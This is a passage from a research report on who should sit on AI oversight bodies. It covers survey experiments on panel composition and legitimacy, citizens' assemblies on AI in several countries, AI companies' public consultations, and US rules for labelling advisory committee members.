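A separate group of respondents read about a committee setting penalties for mistreating farm animals. Women have no special stake in this issue, but respondents again found the process fairer and more trustworthy when the committee was gender-balanced. Mansbridge holds that a group's claim to a seat depends on the decision at hand, but the public seems to treat a mixed panel as a sign of fairness in general.

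Many AI bodies use rules to balance their membership, such as the gender preference and nationality limits on the EU's Scientific Panel, and critics say such rules taint the people who benefit. Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo, in *Electoral Gender Quotas and Democratic Legitimacy*, tested this with more than 17,000 respondents in 12 democracies, who compared all-male local councils with councils that included women, with or without a quota. Respondents thought a balanced council slightly less fair if a quota had produced the balance, but still much fairer than an all-male one, according to the Electoral Reform Society's *Voters prefer decisions made by panels balanced between men and women*. Voters still elect the members under these quotas, whereas officials appoint the members of an AI panel, so a quota could reduce perceived fairness more there.

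### Assemblies that do not match the population

People who hold lottery seats should resemble the public but often do not. Germann measured how much that matters in *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*. (Mini-publics are citizens' assemblies and similar bodies.) In late 2022, 1,308 people in Ireland, where several assemblies have made national news, read about a plan to pay every adult a basic income of €200 a week. The study always had parliament decide against the respondent's own view, because people who get what they want tend to accept almost any procedure.

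In one version, parliament decided alone. In the others, an assembly first recommended the same unwelcome decision. Some assemblies mirrored the population, while others had 5 or 20 percentage points too many university graduates or people who had disagreed with the respondent from the start. Respondents saw the exact figures. The table shows how much each assembly changed the ratings compared with parliament deciding alone.

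| Assembly | Fairness of the process | Willingness to accept the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrors the population | +0.17 | +0.17 |
| 5 points too many graduates | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| 5 points too many opponents | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| 20 points too many graduates | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| 20 points too many opponents | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The gain of 0.17 is about 60% of a standard deviation, which is large for an effect produced by a few sentences in a survey. A 5-point surplus at least halved the gain. A 20-point surplus of opponents eliminated it but did not leave people angrier than if parliament had acted alone. Raising the surplus of graduates from 5 to 20 points made no statistically significant difference. Respondents with degrees disliked that surplus as much as everyone else did, so respondents were not just judging by how many members were like them.

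A 5-point error is hard to avoid. If half the population supports a policy and organisers draw 100 people completely at random, more than a third of draws will contain 45 or fewer supporters, or 55 or more. Refusals make the error worse, and only 3% of the people invited to Belgium's G1000 assembly agreed to come. Quotas for age and sex do not ensure a representative mix of opinions. Germann recommends adding a quota for people's initial views on the subject, which organisers rarely do.

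A study in Luxembourg found a much weaker effect with a real assembly and true figures. In 2022 the government brought together 60 citizens, with 40 substitutes, to advise on climate policy. While they were still meeting, the researchers gave most members of a 2,250-person survey panel one fact each about who was taking part. Some learned that 80% of the assembly's members were satisfied with the government, compared with 60% of the population. Others learned that 36% had no more than an upper secondary education, compared with 46% of the population. A control group received no such fact. Its average willingness to accept the recommendations of such an assembly was 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 10, and none of the six groups given a fact differed significantly from it.

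Some effects did appear within subgroups. People who had been sceptical of the assembly became more accepting, from 5.9 to 6.4, on learning that it had the right share of Luxembourg nationals. People who had been enthusiastic became less accepting on learning that it had too few less-educated members, or too many members who supported the government or put the environment first. The largest drop, almost one point, was among better-educated respondents who learned that less-educated people were under-represented. But testing six facts in four subgroups makes 24 comparisons, and about one of those would look significant by chance. More than one did, several of them narrowly, so these results are suggestive at best.

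The Luxembourg biases were mostly between 10 and 20 points, as large as the ones that did damage in Ireland, and each group was larger too. The results probably differed because the Irish respondents knew that the assembly had recommended something they opposed, and its biased make-up gave them a reason to reject the recommendation. The Luxembourg assembly had not recommended anything yet. If that is right, the make-up of an AI body may attract little interest until it makes a decision that hurts somebody, and its critics will then examine its membership.

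### What people want from AI oversight

The experiment closest to an AI oversight body comes from China. In *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 978 people to imagine that an AI system would calculate a welfare payment due to them, that officials would confirm the amount, and that a group of either political leaders, experts or citizens would supervise the process. Either the AI system, the company's developers or the officials who operated the system had to answer to this group. Each participant read three of the nine combinations and rated them on seven-point scales.

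Participants' trust was highest when citizens were the supervisors, 0.12 points higher than with political leaders and 0.18 points higher than with experts. Experts and political leaders did not differ significantly. Wang and colleagues had expected experts to do best because they can understand the technology. They suspect that many Chinese people see experts as close to the government. If so, the result might not hold where experts look more independent.

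These differences are small. If one person rated the citizens' group and another rated the experts' group, the first would report more trust about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The story contained no mistake by the system, and the researchers expect people to care more after a failure. On the other hand, they dropped 578 of their 1,672 recruits, who could not correctly identify who sat in the supervisory group and who answered to it. The effect is presumably even smaller among the public at large, since a third of the recruits missed the main point of a text they had just read.

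The experiment also compared broad categories. Its results support having members of the public supervise a benefits system, but they cannot show whether people would prefer citizens drawn by lot or a delegate chosen by claimants.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed a much larger sample of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The proposals differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Respondents preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points. They also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but each of these preferences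 was only about a quarter as large.

Lundgren and Tallberg did not vary who would sit on any body, so their results don't directly show whether seats affect public acceptance. Their closest comparison was between governments and firms as rule-makers. Respondents in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred governments, those in Brazil slightly preferred firms, and those in India and South Africa had no clear preference. Respondents overall also had no clear preference for AI in the workplace, where a seat for jobseekers would matter most. People had firmer views on what the rules should achieve than on who should write them, and they may likewise have firmer views on what an oversight body should achieve than on who should sit on it.

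A more direct test exists, but only its design is public. Rozas and Pérez-Durán, in *Which Agency to Regulate AI*, showed a representative sample of 1,200 people in Spain different versions of an EU agency for regulating AI. The versions differed in how member states and stakeholder groups took part in the management board and ethics review committee, and in whether the agency could make binding decisions. Aizenberg and Rimkutė, in *Does diversity matter*, also describe an experiment without giving results. It compares rules made by expert administrators, elected representatives, professional stakeholders and citizens in EU agencies, which is close to the choice an AI body faces.

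### Do people trust experts more?

The Chinese participants' coolness towards experts is not typical. In a conjoint experiment in seven European countries, respondents liked processes in which independent experts designed and carried out a policy, although this varied by subject. Letting the experts make the decision itself did not affect how much respondents liked a process, except on environmental questions. At the benefits office, the public may likewise be happy for specialists to measure what each threshold does and to run the system afterwards, without minding much whether the specialists or someone else chooses between 60 and 85.

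*A Matter of Life or Death* (Christensen, Himmelroos and Setälä, 2020) presented 1,243 Finns with different ways parliament might decide on euthanasia. Involving experts and involving citizens each made the decision seem more legitimate to them, but whether they liked the decision mattered most.

Experts also come from different kinds of institutions. Two further experiments in Finland, with 2,546 respondents, varied whether the experts behind a proposal came from a university, the government or a think tank. They also tested whether the effect of affiliation depended on the subject, the outcome and its importance to respondents. AI bodies need this kind of comparison because an expert seat may go to a professor, a civil servant or a company's chief scientist.

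There is good reason to expect affiliation to matter. In *The politics of expertise in the covid-19 pandemic*, a study based on citizens' juries in five European countries, Leruth and Tortola (2025) distinguish two kinds of trust. Epistemic trust is the belief that experts have the science right. Recommendation trust, a term they take from the philosopher Bennett, is the belief that experts give their advice in the public's interest. Someone may believe every number in a company researcher's report on hiring software and still doubt that its recommendation is in the public's interest.

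Leruth and Tortola also list apparent economic motives among the things that destroy epistemic trust. An AI panel whose experts have ties to the companies they assess could therefore lose both epistemic trust and recommendation trust. Adding a delegate for jobseekers might increase recommendation trust, because people would have someone on the panel whose interests are closer to their own. But it would do little for epistemic trust, which depends on whether the experts seem honest and competent.

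### Approval without power

If people judge a decision partly by who took part in making it, an organisation could invite the right people, ignore them and still win approval. *A Fair Process Matters*, by Hirschl and Hudson, describes a similar puzzle in the writing of constitutions. Many people regard public participation as indispensable because it is thought to give citizens a sense of ownership, but research has found that it has little effect on a constitution's content. Hirschl and Hudson ran two experiments in six countries to find out how participation that changes so little could still win support.

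*All Male Panels*, the full paper on the harassment study, reports that the equal presence of women "legitimizes decisions that go against women's interests". Respondents were more comfortable with lower penalties for harassment if half the committee was female. That may have been reasonable. If four women sat on a committee and it still lowered the penalties, perhaps there were good reasons that the story left out. But that inference only works if the women could speak, vote and see the evidence. The study didn't test this, because the researchers varied only the sex of the members and the decision.

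A vendor of hiring software could exploit this by putting a disabled jobseeker on its advisory board and publicizing her membership, while giving her no vote and no access to the test results. Based on these experiments, the public would probably find the vendor's decisions somewhat fairer, at least until people learned how limited her role was.

People do react when they find out that participation was a sham. Germann cites two earlier experiments in which politicians failed to carry out an assembly's recommendations. In one, the assembly's gain in legitimacy could vanish, and in the other it could become a loss. Rasmussen and Reher's respondents likewise reacted most strongly to business dominance when business also won. The risk to whoever stages a sham therefore depends on journalists, campaigners or the members themselves making it public, and a strict confidentiality rule would lower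 that risk.

High scores in survey experiments cannot establish normative legitimacy, meaning that a body deserves the approval it receives. Respondents know only what the researchers wrote, so a body that listens to its jobseeker member could receive the same scores as one that ignores her.

The experiments probably also exaggerate how much the public notices, because researchers tell every respondent the relevant fact just before asking for a judgement. In Luxembourg, about 70% of survey respondents said they had heard of the climate assembly, a prime minister's project with regular press coverage, but on average they answered only one of three factual questions about it correctly. Hardly anyone will know who sits on a technical panel about AI, so a company or government that adds a seat mainly to win over the public is likely to be disappointed.

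Researchers could test the objection more directly by varying how much power a seat carries as well as who holds it. One version of a story would have no jobseeker on the body, another would have a jobseeker who can only comment, and a third would have one who can vote and whose objections the vendor must answer in public. If respondents liked the second version as much as the third, public approval would be a very poor guide to whether a seat is worth having. Rozas and Pérez-Durán's design partly does this by varying the agency's binding authority along with its membership, but an agency can have binding authority while an individual member has no power over its decisions.

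## What have citizens' assemblies on AI shown?

The survey experiments in Ireland and Luxembourg measured what outsiders think of a citizens' assembly. Assemblies that have met to discuss AI show who agrees to come, what members can learn in a few days and how much of their advice is followed. Since 2024 such assemblies have met in Belgium, Ireland, Switzerland and the United States, and AI companies have run exercises that look similar.

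### How organisers draw the members

When members of a citizens' assembly are selected by lot, people's own choices shape the result as much as chance does. The AI Center at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, organised an assembly for French-speaking Switzerland with the University of Geneva in November 2025. The centre's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives unusually full figures on the selection.

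The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, balanced by age and sex. Each person received a letter with a short questionnaire about AI, which also asked whether they would attend a four-day assembly. Of the 734 people who replied, 177 were interested and available. The organisers set targets for age, sex, education and political position, based partly on population statistics, and chose each volunteer's probability of selection to bring the group as close to those targets as possible. Volunteers from scarcer groups therefore had a better chance of selection. When someone refused or could not come, the organisers drew a replacement from the remaining volunteers in the same way, until they had 40 members.

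A lottery chose who got a letter, and a weighted lottery chose members from those who volunteered. Recipients decided for themselves whether to volunteer, and about 1 in 40 did. The table shows how the group changed. Tertiary education here means a degree from a university or a university of applied sciences, and the political shares leave out people who gave no position.

| | Replied (734) | Willing and available (177) | Members (40) |
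|---|---|---|---|
| Tertiary education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Political left (0–3 on a scale of 0 to 10) | 25.8% | 27.3% | 29.7% |
| Political right (8–10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| Living in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

Graduates were keener to attend than other people, but the weighted draw cut their share to below what it had been among those who replied. The lower share is probably closer to the population's, since graduates are also more likely to fill in a questionnaire about AI. The draw only partly corrected the political balance. The left's share rose further, to eleven people. The 8.1% of members on the right were three of the 37 who gave a position, and a fourth would have almost closed the gap, so one or two refusals can undo a quota in a group this size.

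Geographic representation was worse. Eight members came from Jura and nine from Vaud, although Vaud has more than ten times as many inhabitants. The EPFL AI Center attributes this to refusals, replacements and chance in the draw.

A more important omission is that none of the targets concerned AI. The questionnaire had asked all 734 people how they felt about it (37% were positive and 31% negative), so the organisers could have set a quota for initial views, as Germann recommends. Weighting also cannot add people who never replied. The centre suspects that some stayed away because they did not feel familiar enough with AI. They may well have the most trouble contesting a decision that an AI system helped to make.

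The organisers of a Belgian citizens' panel on AI, which met in early 2024 when Belgium chaired the EU Council, sent half of their 16,200 invitation letters to people in less favourable socioeconomic circumstances, who volunteer less often. They offered €320, childcare and, for people who lived far away, a hotel. According to the Belgian presidency's report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), 1,170 people signed up, about 7%. The extra letters and money narrowed the gap in participation, but only 16% of the 60 members had no more than a lower secondary education, short of the organisers' 22% target.

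Some people who accept a seat never take it up. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) examines 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people without permanent housing and those with the least education dropped out at higher rates than others. Many organisers keep alternates, but they have to pick them before they know who will be missing. The paper's algorithm uses past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out, simulates many possible sets of absentees, and picks the alternates who on average best restore the quotas. On data from real assemblies, it came closer to the quotas than the usual rules of thumb, with fewer alternates.

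### Small groups in a small draw

Even if a purely random panel doubles from 20 members to 40, it has about a 45% chance (0.98⁴⁰) of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the population. The chance is 62% for a jury of 24 and 30% for Belgium's 60-member panel, and it drops below 5% only at about 150 members. A group that is included may still have only one member on the panel, since the chance of drawing two or more in a panel of 40 is 19%.

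A quota can guarantee a group a place only if someone thinks of that group beforehand, and organisers cannot meet dozens of quotas with 40 seats. If a body already knows that its decision will fall hardest on blind applicants, giving their organisation a constituency seat is much more reliable than hoping to draw a blind applicant by lot.

Organisers could also choose members by lot from the affected group. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes "consent assemblies", in which randomly selected people decide whether a company may use data, and on what conditions, on behalf of everyone whose data it wants. Nobody has tried the design, but it would suit a benefits office, which could draw 40 people from its list of claimants to discuss the fraud threshold. A vendor of hiring software also has records of the people who took its tests, though it may not know which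 of them are disabled.

### Four days at EPFL

On the first day the 40 Swiss members agreed on rules for their discussions. Marcel Salathé, co-director of the EPFL AI Center, explained how AI works, what data, computing power and energy it needs, and which open models and Swiss projects exist. Two members of the national parliament, one from the Centre party and one from the Greens, then talked about regulation, data security and Switzerland's dependence on foreign technology. Salathé spoke again on the second day, as did Olga Baranova of CH++, an association that promotes technological competence in Swiss politics. By that evening the members had sorted their concerns into eight clusters.

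Two weeks later they cut the eight issues to five: the role of the state, access and education, work, telling human output from AI output, and responsible practices. Small groups each took one and drafted objectives and proposals. On the last day the whole assembly debated the drafts, voted where it had to choose, and edited the wording together on a large screen.

The members made 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit whether AI users follow good practice, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a right for authors to refuse to let AI use their work. They also want more public money for sports clubs, theatres and scouts, so that people keep meeting in person. Most of these proposals are broad, and someone else would have to work out details such as the rate of the levy and the powers of the auditors.

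Questionnaire respondents could pick two priorities for Swiss AI policy, and preventing unemployment made up only 9% of their picks. The assembly, which had four days of discussion, made work one of its five issues, with four proposals. The comparison is loose, because five issues leave more room than two picks, but it suggests that members who had time to talk brought up matters that rank low in a short survey.

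In one proposal, the members asked for lasting public funding for AI research, citing examples that included EPFL and Apertus, an open language model that EPFL helped build. Salathé, the assembly's main expert, helps run the centre that organised and partly funded the assembly. That does not show that he steered anyone. In the questionnaire, 57% of people trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, against 10% for technology companies, so a random group might have asked for the same thing unprompted. Members also rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But people can rate the tone of a briefing much more easily than they can notice what it left out, and an expert with no stake in Swiss research funding would have been a simple safeguard.

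### Who sets the question and who briefs the members

In Belgium, the foreign ministry (FPS Foreign Affairs) chose AI as the theme because it had become a hot topic. It also set the questions, asking the panel how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brings, and what European governments and companies should focus on for the next five years. The organisers wanted a vision rather than recommendations. They deliberately left out how the technology works because they thought the members' expertise was "social and human, not technological". The members wrote nine key messages, including that AI should help workers without replacing them and that a human should stay involved in its decisions.

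Petit and Oleart (2026), who observed the panel, argue in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that its design determined much of the outcome. They report that most of the more than 40 experts came from academia, consulting and business, and that trade unions and critical digital rights groups were absent. The organisers' reading list included books by the president of Microsoft and the head of its AI division. When members were quite critical of AI in the early sessions, the organisers changed their choice of speakers for the last session to "re-balance" the discussion. Petit and Oleart call this "citizenwashing", meaning that officials used the public to lend legitimacy to a policy they already had.

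The members became more favourable to AI. Their average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5 between the first weekend and the last, and their agreement that AI threatens jobs fell from 2.9 to 1.5. The Swiss members also became more favourable. Learning about AI could explain these changes, and so could hearing from speakers who favoured it. Nobody can separate the two effects without a comparison group that heard different speakers.

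Petit and Oleart's criticism of the content goes too far, though. They describe the panel's economic ideas as mostly calls for private investment and low taxes, but the members also wrote that AI monopolies were unsustainable and gave a few companies too much power, and they suggested a robot tax to pay for training. A Press Club Brussels account noted a gap between the members' concerns and the EU's AI Act, especially on deepfakes and the environment. The stronger criticism is that the panel met too late to affect the AI Act, the law that mattered most. Negotiators had agreed on it in December 2023, eleven weeks before the panel's first meeting. When the panel ended, an official guaranteed that its work would reach politicians, which is not a promise to act on it.

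Ireland's jury had a narrower task. Between September and December 2024, its 24 members considered whether the country should use more AI in healthcare (Saintraint, 2025, *IPPOSI Citizens' Jury on AI in Healthcare*). The organiser, IPPOSI, brings together patient organisations, scientists and industry. It settled the topic and questions after consulting its members, other stakeholders and jurors from earlier exercises. The jurors were drawn from 371 applicants to match the census on gender, age, location, ethnicity and education. They questioned witnesses from healthcare, ethics, technology and patient advocacy in six online sessions and then met for a weekend. An independent panel oversaw the process.

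The jurors made 25 recommendations. The main ones, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*, were a statutory regulator that would license AI in healthcare and punish breaches, and a separate commissioner who would handle the public's complaints. Jurors voted on a scale of "love it", "like it", "live with it", "lament it" and "loathe it", and a recommendation passed if at least 80% chose one of the first three, or 20 people if all 24 voted. A recommendation could therefore pass if every juror chose "live with it", but fail if 19 loved it and five disliked it. This rule favours advice that few people object to, which may partly explain why assemblies' lists are long and mild.

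The most recent assembly met in spring 2026 in Snohomish County, north of Seattle. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that the county council supported it after journalists revealed how local officials in Washington State were using ChatGPT. Members were to advise on the county's own use of AI. They heard from law and IT professors, leaders of AI companies and a former prime minister of Norway, but no county employees. The county executive had kept its staff away to protect the assembly's independence, although one of the councillors behind the assembly had recommended sending people from the IT department. Several members wondered why they could not talk to the people they were writing rules for. Excluding the staff removed one source of pressure but left members without access to the people who knew how the county's systems worked.

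The assembly's set question also limited what members could discuss. Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school, complained that facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental effects of data centres because the assembly was about the county's own powers. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to attach them as an appendix.

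The assembly passed 35 recommendations, again with an 80% threshold. It recommended that staff disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, that humans always make the final decisions, and that residents have legal recourse if their data leaks. A recommendation to use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace whole departments, got 79%. KNKX counts 29 members, and 23 out of 29 is 79%, so the recommendation apparently failed by one vote. The National Civic League, which helped support the assembly, gives 40 members in *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, but no whole number of votes out of 40 comes to 79%. If both counts are right, more than a quarter of the members had left before the final vote.

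### Forums and surveys by AI companies

AI companies have consulted larger numbers of people. In November 2025, Meta and five other firms (Cohere, DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal) took part in a forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports a sample of 503 people in India and the United States. The guiding questions were how people should use agents and where they see the most value in them. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* presents the forum as a way to put ordinary people at the centre of decisions about agents. Tech Policy Press describes two earlier forums, in which 1,500 people from six countries discussed chatbots and agents and were generally open to them if companies informed users properly.

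A sample of 503 is large enough to include small groups, since it would have about ten people from a group that is 2% of the population. But asking where users see the most value assumes that participants will use agents, and it leaves little room for people affected by other people's agents, such as a receptionist who spends the day answering them.

Anthropic, with the Collective Intelligence Project, had about 1,000 people help draft principles for an AI system. In August 2025 OpenAI reported on a survey that compared the views of more than 1,000 people around the world with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) states that the public largely agreed with the document and that the company made changes where people disagreed. This is the clearest case of anyone adopting the results of these exercises, because OpenAI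 owns the document and can edit it. But OpenAI also designed the survey, interpreted the disagreements and decided which ones deserved a change. Respondents could not require it to act on their views, and a survey does not give people days to question witnesses and change their minds.

| | Who set the question | Who briefed the members | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian panel, 2024 (60 members) | Foreign ministry | Experts from academia, business and government | An official guaranteed to pass the messages on to politicians |
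| Irish jury, 2024 (24) | IPPOSI, after consultation | Witnesses from healthcare, ethics, technology and patient groups | Open letter to two ministers; no government reply by February 2025 |
| EPFL assembly, 2025 (40) | EPFL AI Center, with members choosing the issues | EPFL's co-director, CH++, two politicians | Organisers are publicising the proposals |
| Snohomish assembly, 2026 (29) | County council | Professors, company leaders, a former prime minister | Council to consider the report it received in July 2026 |
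| Industry forum, 2025 (503) | Six companies and Stanford's lab | Stanford's lab ran the process | Each company decides for itself |
| OpenAI survey, 2025 (over 1,000) | OpenAI | Nobody; it was a survey | OpenAI changed parts of its Model Spec |

### Broad advice and technical advice

People drawn by lot can learn enough in a few days to give sensible broad advice. The Irish, Swiss and American members all called for measures that specialists in AI regulation also want, such as human responsibility for decisions and independent checks on the systems. There is much less evidence that members can handle technical questions. None of these assemblies had to judge a developer's test results, and members had trouble when they tried to write something technical.

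In Snohomish one group proposed that the county stop using any AI system with an error rate above 15%, and others wanted a limit closer to 5%. The effect of such a limit depends on what counts as an error. At the benefits office, a threshold of 60 meant 5,050 mistakes in 100,000 claims, counting both missed frauds and frozen honest claims. That is an error rate of 5.05%, so a 5% limit would only just forbid it. But software that never flagged anyone would make 1,000 mistakes, one for each fraud, and would pass both limits with an error rate of 1%. A data scientist in the room could have quickly pointed this out and suggested separate limits for missed frauds and frozen honest claims.

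The Swiss members asked for a label guaranteeing that a human made the work, with a tamper-proof digital signature, perhaps on a blockchain. A signature shows who signed a file and whether anyone has changed it since. It cannot show whether the signer pasted the text from a chatbot, so it would not solve the real problem the members had identified.

These examples support giving members better technical help while drafting more than they support keeping members out of the subject. Once someone has defined the two kinds of error, 29 residents can weigh them against each other as well as a panel of engineers can.

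The members often saw this limit themselves, and three groups wanted a body that would outlast them to do the detailed, continuing work. Snohomish's assembly asked for a human oversight board of independent technical experts, community members and county employees, which would classify each system by risk and plan its audits. The Swiss members asked for an audit body, and the Irish jurors for a regulator.

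A union or a patients' organisation has less need to ask for follow-up, because it has staff who can read the government's reply, complain about it and turn up at the next meeting. An assembly disbands, and its members have no office from which to ask what happened to their advice. Nor can the public remove them if that advice is bad. The Belgian members were plainly worried about the lack of follow-up, and made it one of the four opening points of their report.

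### France's climate convention as a test

All the AI assemblies are recent, and their organisers promised little. France's Citizens' Convention on Climate is a better test of whether governments act on such advice, because President Emmanuel Macron made about as strong a promise as a government can. He said he would submit its proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or put them directly into regulations. From October 2019 to June 2020, 150 people chosen by lot worked out how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a socially fair way. They had months rather than days, and lawyers helped them turn their ideas into legal text. Petit and Oleart note that Missions Publiques, the consultancy that organised the Belgian AI panel, also helped run the French convention.

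The convention produced 149 proposals. Macron rejected three of them at once, including a tax on dividends and a lower speed limit on motorways, and accepted the rest, but others were later weakened or dropped. Members had proposed to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in less than four hours. The 2021 climate law set the limit at two and a half hours, which spared most of the busy routes. Macron also promised a referendum on the members' proposal for a constitutional duty to protect the environment, but the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording and the government dropped the plan in July 2021. In March 2021 the environmental news site Reporterre counted only about 10% of the proposals as taken up unchanged. The government's tally was far higher because it included proposals that ministers had altered.

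The members met again in February 2021 and gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how far it had taken their proposals into account. Some had already founded an association to keep up the pressure. An assembly can therefore follow up if it reconvenes, but the low score did not restore the proposals, even though it made headlines.

The French outcome is discouraging for AI assemblies, none of which had a president's promise behind it. But French law did change, and probably further than it would have without the convention. Ireland had better uptake under different conditions. Its citizens' assembly recommended in 2017 that the country liberalise its abortion law, and voters removed the constitutional ban in a referendum the next year. The assembly's recommendation concerned essentially one question, and voters made the final decision. A list of 20 or 35 recommendations lets a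 government adopt the easy ones and say it has listened. Snohomish has a modest protection against this. According to the Everett Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots*, the council is expected to say which proposals it does or does not plan to implement, and why.

### Proposals for standing assemblies

Ireland may also hold a national assembly on AI. The parliamentary committee on AI recommended one in its first interim report, among 85 recommendations, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*. The committee repeated the recommendation in its second interim report, on 9 June 2026. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the committee's vice-chair, James Geoghegan, whose party is in the governing coalition, in support. The government had not set one up by then.

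In Britain, a standing citizens' assembly on AI is still only a recommendation to ministers. The Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports that the University of Edinburgh has proposed an assembly on AI and society with permanent funding and a continuing role in the UK government's decisions. The proposal came out of a one-day event in spring 2026 for 99 people, most of them from government, the health service, finance, universities and civil society. The assembly's members would be chosen by lot, although the people at the event were largely stakeholders.

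The Brussels region runs its climate assemblies as a series. *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles* (Hannaert, 2026) describes the fourth, for which about 65 residents were due to meet in autumn 2026 to discuss responsible digital technology. A group of outside experts advises the members and helps to analyse their proposals. Each new assembly in such a series can ask what happened to the previous one's advice, if someone gives it that task, but it cannot easily keep the previous members' knowledge.

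Connected by Data's *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance* sets out a campaign to make community assemblies and global deliberation central to international AI governance. In July 2026, the campaign published recommendations for the UN's next Global Dialogue. Landemore's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a global citizens' assembly on how fast frontier AI should develop, independent of both AI companies and national governments. That independence would make the steering that Petit and Oleart saw in Brussels less likely, but it would also mean that no government or company had promised to act on the assembly's advice. In France, even a president's promise did not ensure that an assembly's advice was followed.

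## What happens when a seat's label does not match the person in it?

Anyone can check the label on a lottery seat by finding out whether the draw picked the holder. For an expert or constituency seat, an official chooses both the person and the label, and the two may not match. A minister can present a company's paid adviser as an independent expert, or give a jobseekers' seat to someone jobseekers don't know. The label matters even if the public never reads it, because it determines which rules the holder must follow. The United States has used two labels for outside advisers since the early 1960s, and government auditors have checked how departments use them.

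### Two labels in American law

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs the committees of outsiders that advise US departments and agencies. Congress passed it partly because it thought special interests had too much influence over officials. Nazzaro (2008), in *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, counted 915 such committees with about 65,000 members in the 2007 financial year. The paper is testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal departments for Congress.

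A "special government employee" is an expert whom a department hires for at most 130 days a year to give their own best judgement. Congress created this category in 1962, with looser conflict-of-interest rules, because the rules for ordinary officials made outside experts hard to hire. A "representative" speaks for an outside group with a stake in the subject, such as an industry, a union or consumers. According to GAO's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2004), departments expect representatives to bring "a particular and known bias".

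One candidate for the hiring body's seat for disabled jobseekers was an engineer who uses a wheelchair and works for a software company. If American law applied and the department appointed her as a special government employee, she would have to list her income sources and assets, and those of her husband and dependent children, every year. A criminal law would forbid her to help review her own employer's product unless an official granted a waiver because the need for her services outweighed the potential conflict of interest. She could still help to write a rule that affected all software firms alike, as long as her job was her only financial interest in it. The exemption that allows this does not cover shares in her employer.

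If the department appointed the same woman as a representative, she would file no form, and nobody would have to ask whether her company sells hiring software. The lighter treatment makes sense for most representatives, since it would be absurd to screen a union official for bias towards unions, but it assumes that representatives have no other biases.

### Biologists who represented biology

The GAO reviewed nine departments and agencies for its 2004 report. Three of them, the Departments of Agriculture, Energy and the Interior, had appointed most or all of their committee members as representatives, even on committees that were supposed to give independent scientific advice. The charter of Agriculture's committee on microbes in food, for example, called for impartial advice, and Interior wanted its earthquake committee's independent view of a government research programme. Some members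 officially represented a scientific field, such as biology or toxicology. The departments did not check these members for conflicts of interest because they were appointed as representatives.

The subject matter did not require the three departments to appoint experts as representatives. The Environmental Protection Agency, NASA and the health department appointed special government employees to committees that dealt with similar questions, and checked them for conflicts of interest. When GAO asked the three departments for their reasons, officials described a long-standing habit. In 2002, the Office of Government Ethics had worried that some agencies were deliberately using the representative label to spare members the disclosure forms. The Office's own conflict-of-interest guidance had made this possible. Since 1982 it had allowed representatives to speak for any "recognizable group of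 persons", which arguably includes toxicologists.

GAO established that the department would probably not have known if a member had a conflict of interest. It did not try to establish whether any member had one, so its report is not evidence that somebody with shares in a food company biased the advice on microbes.

The ethics office corrected its guidance in July 2004. According to GAO, it told agencies that knowing a field does not make a person the representative of that field, and that members chosen for their expertise should be special government employees. It also told agencies that had labeled members as representatives to avoid disclosure to correct the labels immediately. The ethics office issued a second document in August 2005 because officials had misread the laws that create committees. These laws often require members who "represent" various backgrounds, and officials had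 taken this to mean that the members were representatives. The office explained that the word may only describe the mix of people that Congress wanted.

Four years after the first report, the practice had not clearly ended. Nazzaro told Congress that, taking all their committees together, the same three departments had continued it through the 2007 financial year. On scientific and technical committees, one department still appointed mainly representatives, and another appointed fewer than before but still a majority. The third had largely stopped in 2006, then filled two new committees with representatives who perhaps should have had the other label. In the government's public database, one department listed some members as representatives of the advisory committee they sat on.

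Nazzaro called such appointments "likely" misuse because the evidence came from database entries and the committees' subjects, not from interviews with members. The government-wide share of representatives fell only slightly, from just over 17% in 2005 to about 16% in 2007, or roughly 10,000 people. Most were presumably genuine representatives. But the agency that oversees the committee system could only advise departments, and its director reported that some felt free to ignore the guidance because "it is not in the law".

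GAO had also proposed that agencies give genuine representatives ethics training and ask whether they had any other interest, such as shares or a patent, that might cast doubt on their participation. The ethics office replied that it had no authority over people who were not government employees, and the proposal lapsed. Members labeled as representatives therefore go unscreened, and the ethics office has no power to require screening.

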